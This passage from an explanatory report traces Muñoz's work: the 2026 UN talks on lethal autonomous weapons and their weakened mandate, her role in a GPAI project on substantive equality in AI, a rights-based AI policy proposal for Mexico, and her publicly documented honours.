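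Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons. The Dutch government, whose ambassador chaired the group, welcomed the agreement as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The campaign group Human Rights Watch was less pleased. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the text as a sufficient foundation for negotiations but said it did not fully reflect the progress made.

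States also disagreed about what the text meant. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye held that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Halfway through, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority also backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW needs consensus, and Russia and the United States weakened the proposal step by step. At about two o'clock on the last morning, 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument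 that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and ninety minutes later they had been removed.

States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open what it would contain and whether it would be binding. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using such technology.

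The result supports the 2023 article's conclusion that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, for example through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. But a treaty made without Russia and the United States would not bind them, just as the cluster munitions treaty does not.

### Disability in the texts

The diplomats' texts address bias more readily than disability. In a statement to the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the draft's references to "preventing and mitigating bias". That wording could cover disabled people, but it does not by itself require anyone to consider them. As Løvold describes it, the November mandate settles no content, so supporters would still have to negotiate any provision on disability.

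A separate UN process deals with military AI more broadly. General Assembly resolution 80/58, of December 2025, warns that biased data could have consequences related to "gender, racial, age or social aspects". *Disability Rights, Autonomous Weapons, and Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Howard and Bernasky, 2026), a policy paper from Cape Breton University in Canada, calls for future resolutions to add disability to that list and for any treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to include disability as a separate agenda item.

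Their paper has much in common with the article that Muñoz co-wrote. Both rely on Article 11, call for disabled people to take part in the talks, and quote the same passage by Quinn about assistive devices. But their paper does not cite the article, and the similarities may come from Quinn's report and the disability convention. Howard and Bernasky go further by proposing that every military AI system be required to meet a disability-rights standard, assessed by disabled people and their organisations.

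## Equality in AI policy and public recognition

At the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), Muñoz turned from weapons to civilian AI, such as the systems that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. She brought the idea of inclusion from her work with mine survivors.

### A government's nominee

Muñoz served at GPAI as an independent expert, not as Mexico's representative. According to GPAI's *Expert participation*, a term lasts one or two years and is renewable. Experts volunteer about six to eight hours a month for working group meetings, which would have come to four or five working weeks over Muñoz's two years. They can also propose and advise on projects.

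No public document seems to explain why Mexico's foreign ministry chose her in 2020. She has described lobbying the ministry on autonomous weapons, so its officials may have known her from that work. She joined as a disarmament campaigner, since GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI* (2020) lists her affiliation as SEHLAC.

The working group on responsible AI had 30 members. Nearly two-thirds were academics, and only about four came from non-profit organisations. Others worked for companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and IBM. Muñoz also joined the nine volunteers who steered the group's first project, a review of existing efforts to make AI responsible. They chose The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, from nine bidders and went over its drafts in October and November 2020.

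The review found that many of these efforts had struggled to gather views from a representative range of people. It recommended that the group develop good practices on diversity and inclusion. The group agreed but left the subject for the medium and long term, and planned its first committees on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance.

### The project on diversity and gender equality

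The group later took up inclusion in a project called "Towards Real Diversity and Gender Equality in Artificial Intelligence". The project had support from two Montreal organisations, the AI research institute Mila and CEIMIA, a centre that assists GPAI's working groups. CEIMIA's *Towards real diversity and gender equality in artificial intelligence* says the project aimed to give governments and others practical tools for including women and marginalised groups at every stage of AI, from design to evaluation. It was also supposed to measure results with internationally agreed indicators.

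More than 200 people from over 50 countries took part in the consultations, according to *AI for everyone?*, an article on the OECD's website about the results. Derechos Digitales, Research ICT Africa and Data-Pop Alliance organised meetings for particular regions and groups. The organisers also heard from the International Disability Alliance, Guatemala's association of blind people and a health commission for First Nations in Quebec. With an average of about four people per country, the consultations could reveal problems but not show how common they were.

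The final report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, came out in November 2024. Mila (2024) called it the most comprehensive policy report to date on its subject, though Mila was one of the organisations launching it.

### What Muñoz did

The A+ Alliance profile says that Muñoz led the project's design. Other documents give her smaller roles, mainly because they describe later stages.

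The best support for the profile is in Hellegren Létourneau's acknowledgements in *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations*, a companion to the final report. They list Muñoz first among twelve people who first proposed the project, and the order is not alphabetical. Her position is consistent with a leading role in the design but doesn't prove one.

CEIMIA's project page lists Muñoz in the advisory group. The page probably dates from early in the project, since nine of the group's ten members were among the original proposers. By 2024 she had gone from volunteer expert to consultant. She was no longer on the advisory list, and the guide marks her as under contract to the project.

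*Hacia igualdad sustantiva* (Hellegren Létourneau, 2025), the Spanish edition of the report, lists Muñoz as one of five consultants who contributed. She helped start the project and took part in working sessions for the policy guide, but she did not write or lead the final report. Isadora Hellegren Létourneau of Mila prepared the text, and Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila led the project.

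### Equality beyond unbiased data

Substantive equality means equal opportunities and results in practice, not only equal treatment in the wording of rules. In AI policy, it covers much more than bias in data.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets help with rent. The engineers find that it rejects too many disabled applicants because it learned from past decisions by prejudiced staff. They correct the data, and applicants with the same income and rent now get the same answer. But a blind tenant whose screen reader cannot read the online form never gets an answer. Another tenant is wrongly rejected, doesn't know that software made the decision, and cannot afford a lawyer.

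A city that wanted substantive equality would have to deal with these problems too, and ask whether tenants needed such a system at all. *AI for everyone?* argues that policymakers should start from communities and the technologies they need, rather than simply "add" marginalised groups to discussions about AI.

### Four of the recommendations

The report makes fourteen recommendations on design, participation, accountability and access to justice. The city's rent system can illustrate one from each area.

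The guide recommends that governments permit the use of sensitive personal data, such as information on health or ethnicity. An auditor cannot tell whether the rent system rejects more disabled people unless someone has recorded who is disabled. The same records could expose people if the city lost or misused them, so the guide also recommends strong safeguards. It cites New Zealand's Māori Data Governance Model as an example of a community controlling its own information.

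The guide also recommends giving people a legal right to take part before a public body makes a decision about AI, modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a say in environmental decisions. Under such a right, the city would have to consult tenants before it bought the system. The guide recommends paying participants for their time and budgeting for sign language and Indigenous-language interpreters. Muñoz and her co-authors had asked for similar support for disabled people at the talks on autonomous weapons.

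Human rights impact assessments should be compulsory before a system goes into use. In the city's case, assessors might test whether someone with an intellectual impairment could complete the application. The city would have to publish the findings, and might decide to keep its human caseworkers.

The report recommends easing the burden of proof for people already harmed. A rejected tenant cannot inspect the software, so a court might require the city to justify its decisions once she had shown that disabled applicants did worse. The report also recommends letting equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, bring complaints without an identifiable victim. That would help when nobody knows that a system has treated them unfairly.

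The guide also lists "promising practices", including Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a career programme that Mila runs with an Indigenous education charity, and the Feminist AI Research Network, which has nearly 100 members. Mila co-led the project and Muñoz belongs to the network, so neither listing is an independent endorsement.

### Can anyone measure or enforce it?

Critics can object that duties this broad are hard to measure and enforce. A judge can easily establish whether a city published an assessment, but would find it much harder to decide whether the city gave tenants a meaningful part in the design. A city that held two badly attended meetings could say it had done so.

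Hellegren Létourneau proposes that officials set goals, budgets and deadlines, choose indicators together with the people affected, and test systems for bias before and after they go into use. Officials should also keep a public record of discriminatory results and tell the people they consulted what became of their suggestions. The guide relies on legislation, purchasing rules, audits, liability and the equality bodies for enforcement.

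This is a good answer for the legal recommendations, because a parliament can make assessments compulsory and a court can stop a city that skips one. It is less convincing for participation and inclusive design, because the guide lets each government choose its own indicators and sets no minimum. A ministry could count the workshops it held and report success even if nothing changed for attendees.

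*AI for everyone?* leaves countries this freedom so that they can adapt the recommendations to their own laws and resources. But this makes governments difficult to compare, and the project had originally promised internationally agreed indicators. The article suggests using the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries' policies and commitments. The index could show that a country has no rules on assessments, but good written rules would not prove that tenants were treated fairly.

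### Who has used the report

GPAI's and the OECD's member governments did not approve the report or the guide, and neither document represents their positions. According to the guide, the texts did not go through approval because the project began before GPAI merged with the OECD in mid-2024. The working group itself agreed to publish them. The governments have therefore neither rejected the recommendations nor committed to following them.

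The OECD posted the report on its website in May 2025, with a disclaimer, and the Spanish edition followed in June. That spring, in a training session on internet governance in Africa titled *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, Moyo (2025) discussed how national and regional policies there could include the report's ideas.

There seems to be no public record of a government basing a law or policy on the report. Karen de Brouwer Vásquez, an official from Mexico's foreign ministry, sat on the advisory group, so at least one government knew the work well. Officials can use a report without citing it, but if this one had strongly influenced a national law, some trace would probably have appeared after two years.

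### The proposal for Mexico

Muñoz, Ricaurte and seven others also wrote a policy proposal for Mexico, Muñoz's own country. They dated it 10 August 2024 and posted it on Zenodo, a public research archive, on 7 October, six days after Claudia Sheinbaum became president. They addressed it first to decision-makers in all three branches of government, especially the president. Some of the nine had been Mexico's experts at GPAI, and others belonged to the Feminist AI Research Network. They thanked de Brouwer for her support but signed in a personal capacity.

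They call for a "sovereign" AI policy centred on human rights. They argue that countries in the global South supply raw materials, data, cheap labour and customers for AI but have little say in how it is governed. Mexico should therefore decide which parts of the industry it wants to develop, and let the people most likely to be harmed help set its priorities.

The fourteen main recommendations include:

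- a national strategy that names the institutions responsible and sets budgets, indicators and ways to repair harm
- open and participatory decisions about government AI, including transparent contracts
- analysis of the effects on human rights before, during and after a system's use
- stronger privacy laws, with penalties that deter violations
- public investment in computing, education and research
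- protection for workers in the digital economy

Another recommendation is to regulate how the police, the armed forces and other state institutions use AI, to prevent mass surveillance and discrimination. Of the recommendations, this is closest to Muñoz's earlier work. Mariana Díaz, her co-author on autonomous weapons, also signed the proposal, but its parts aren't individually credited.

The proposal has much in common with the GPAI report, including an emphasis on participation and remedies for harm. It pays more attention to industry and infrastructure, which matter to a country that buys much of its technology abroad. However, its list of main recommendations gives no costs or order of priority, so a new government would have had to decide what to do first.

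Mexico has since acted partly in line with the proposal and partly against it. A new federal agency for digital transformation and telecommunications began work in January 2025, and that November the government announced plans for a public supercomputer, which fits the call for public computing capacity. Between those dates, Mexico abolished INAI, the independent institute that oversaw data protection, and transferred its work to a ministry. This is hard to reconcile with the call for stronger privacy protection, because the government now supervises its own use of personal data. None of these steps is evidence of the proposal's influence, since the government could have taken them without reading it.

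### Publications, invitations and honours

The A+ Alliance says that UNESCO and Mila have published her work but gives no title or date, so it is unclear which text it means or what she argued.

According to the same profile, the UN Security Council invited her as a panellist. This is plausible, since Mexico was a member of the council in 2021 and 2022, and council members often hold informal meetings with outside speakers. But the profile doesn't name the meeting, and no other source confirms the invitation. The profile also lists invitations from Mexico's Supreme Court, the Organization of American States and Austria's foreign ministry. An invitation from the Mexican Senate is easier to confirm, because she presented her paper on autonomous weapons at a forum there in 2020.

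Muñoz's best-documented honour is a profile by the Nobel Women's Initiative. The A+ Alliance dates the profile to 2020, and it was probably part of the initiative's series for the 16 Days of Activism, a yearly campaign against gender-based violence. Women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize founded the initiative, but its recognition is not a Nobel Prize.

Whether Muñoz has appeared on the yearly list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" could not be confirmed. The 2022 list, published by Women in AI Ethics, includes Saiph Savage, another signatory of the Mexican proposal, but not Muñoz or Díaz. A committee chooses the women from nominations, including self-nominations. It gives priority to underrepresented groups and tries to name different women each year. The list is unranked.
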